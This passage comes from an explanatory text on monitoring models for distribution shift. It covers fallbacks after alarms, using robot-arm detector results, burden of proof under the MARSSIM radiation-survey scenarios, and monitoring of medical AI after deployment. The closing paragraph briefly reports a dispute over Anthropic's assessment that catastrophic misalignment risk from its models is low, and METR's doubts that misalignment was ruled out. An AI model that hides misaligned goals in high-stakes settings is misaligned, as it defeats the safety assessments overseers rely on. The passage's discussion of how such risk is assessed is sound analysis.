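The rule so far assumes that a correct alarm prevents the harm. But an alarm only triggers a fallback, such as stopping a machine or handing the decision to a person, and the fallback may fail or cause damage itself. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can you trust your Agent?* that detection is useless without a fallback that can keep the system safe.

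Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They then introduced five changes that were not part of its training and ran the arm 100 times with each. A run counted as dangerous if the arm dropped the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. They replayed each dangerous run, stopping the arm earlier each time, to see whether this could have prevented the drop.

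The table shows how often stopping the arm would have worked, and the results for PEDM, the best of three detectors at raising the alarm in time. PEDM predicts what will happen next and raises an alarm if the outcome is far enough from the prediction.

| Change | Dangerous runs | Preventable by stopping | PEDM: alarm in time | PEDM: unnecessary alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
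| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

Even with perfect timing, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 dangerous runs with the moving box. On average, the arm had to stop about 10 time steps before the drop when the box started near the edge, and about 20 when the box was moving.

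The detectors scored well on AUROC, one of the usual measures, averaging about 90% at telling changed runs from ordinary ones. But PEDM raised the alarm in time in an average of only 65% of dangerous cases, and it raised an unnecessary alarm in 81% of the others. The other two detectors did worse on both counts. Here, an alarm that comes too late to help counts as a miss, and an alarm about a harmless change counts as false, even though something did change.

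The cost-based rule can account for the fallback. If the fallback prevents only a fraction s of the harm, a correct alarm avoids a cost of s × C_miss instead of C_miss, so the likelihood ratio needed for an alarm rises by a factor of 1/s. For the conversation monitor, a fallback that worked in 27 of 68 cases would raise the break-even cost ratio from about 26 to 65.

If the fallback is worse than the degraded model, s is negative and acting on even a correct alarm does harm. Suppose the classifier's error rate has risen from 10% to 15%, but the doctors who would replace it err in 18% of cases. Withdrawing the classifier would then increase errors. The operators' margin should reflect how good the alternative is, as well as how good the model used to be.

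An agent in an unfamiliar situation could ask a person for help instead of stopping. It would still need something safe to do while it waited, and if thousands of agents share a few supervisors, many requests may go unanswered. A car on a motorway, for example, cannot safely stop in its lane to wait for a reply. Haider and colleagues suggest that a vehicle may slow down when it meets something unknown, giving up some performance to keep its passengers safe.

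Operators can also make false alarms matter less by choosing a less disruptive first response, such as labelling more data before deciding whether to withdraw the model. In the classifier example, they could use the lenient threshold of 13 errors in 100, then label 470 new cases after each alarm and withdraw the model only if those contain at least 59 errors. This procedure would withdraw a healthy model about 1% of the time. It would leave a model with a 15% error rate in service about 29% of the time, compared with 57% under the single 5% test on 100 cases. If the model is healthy, the second stage adds an average of about 94 labelled cases.

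Waiting for extra labels does not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed shifts, because the model keeps running until they arrive. The delay may be acceptable for a music recommender but not for a system that controls a drug dose.

### Who has to provide the evidence

When people can't agree on how serious each kind of error is or on the prior probability, regulators can instead decide which side must provide evidence. US agencies face this choice when deciding whether to release land and buildings that may be contaminated with radioactive material. Their joint guidance, the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), describes a survey for each of the two possible null hypotheses.

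In Scenario A, the null hypothesis is that the site exceeds the permitted level of radioactivity, so the test's significance level limits the probability of releasing a contaminated site. In Scenario B, the null is that the site meets the limit, so the significance level limits the probability of holding back a clean one. MARSSIM tells planners to define both errors, examine their consequences and decide which is worse near the limit before choosing the null hypothesis. In shift detection, the choice of null usually comes first, and it is often the software's default of no change.

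A simplified example shows who pays for a shortage of data. Suppose the limit is 100 units, individual measurements have a standard deviation of 40, and the test uses a normal approximation at the 5% level:

| True average | Measurements | Released under Scenario A | Released under Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (clean enough) | 9 | 44% | 99.9% |
| 80 (clean enough) | 36 | 91% | More than 99.9% |
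| 110 (too contaminated) | 9 | 0.8% | 81% |
| 110 (too contaminated) | 36 | 0.1% | 56% |

Under Scenario A, the owner of the cleaner site has a reason to pay for more measurements, because they raise the site's chance of release from 44% to 91%. Under Scenario B, the owner of the contaminated site has a reason to take as few as possible. MARSSIM warns that too few samples lead to unnecessary clean-up under Scenario A and to the release of contaminated sites under Scenario B.

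The owner can also make release easier under Scenario A by cleaning the site to well below the limit. Similarly, a model's developers could make it more accurate than required. A classifier with a 5% error rate would pass the reversed test on 100 cases about 94% of the time, compared with 32% for one with a 10% error rate.

Under MARSSIM, a higher error rate at the limit can be acceptable if the test rarely releases sites far above it. The manual assumes that the health risk from radiation rises in proportion to the dose, so a site 10% above the limit is only 10% more dangerous than one exactly at it. If harm instead rises sharply past a threshold, the manual recommends a low error rate at that threshold. Planners therefore have to consider the probability of release across the whole range of contamination.

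A shift monitor needs the same analysis. If each percentage point of lost accuracy does about the same harm, missing a small loss is tolerable as long as the monitor reliably catches large ones. But if a small loss could cause more errors than a safety system's backup can handle, the monitor has to reliably detect a loss of that size.

Scenario B also has legitimate uses, such as checking whether a site is distinguishable from the natural background. No survey could prove that a site contains no added radioactivity, for the same reason that no useful test exists for a reversed null without a margin. The Science Advisory Board of the US Environmental Protection Agency supported including Scenario B in MARSSIM. But Scenario B protects the public only if planners take enough measurements to detect contamination that matters, and the manual advises against using imprecise instruments for it.

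Drug regulation usually resembles Scenario A. In Campbell and Gustafson's example of a new drug formulation, a trial too small to show that absorption is within the permitted range counts against the maker, no matter how similar the formulation is to the original.

The burden of proof is less clear for medical AI already in use. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, US FDA guidance stresses statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. A review cited in the paper found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the agency had a plan for monitoring after deployment. But a test can be statistically valid under either null hypothesis, so requiring validity does not settle who bears the burden of proof. In the tests the paper proposes, the null hypothesis is that the model still complies, as in Scenario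 B.

There is a case for changing the presumption once a model is in use. A model that has passed a demanding evaluation is less likely to be bad than an untested one, and withdrawing it may disrupt patients' care. The case weakens as the evaluation gets older and the population changes, and it weakens further if operators collect few labels, because under Scenario B they can then keep the model by default. Dolin and colleagues accept that no monitor can minimise false alarms, delays and labelling costs while also giving the finest detail about subgroups. They want practitioners to choose a balance for each setting and state their priorities openly.

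A similar dispute has arisen over the safety of the most capable AI models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment in October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes METR as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. That was METR's best guess, but it did not think Anthropic's report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. A best guess would be enough if the models were presumed safe until shown otherwise, but not if Anthropic had to prove that they were safe.
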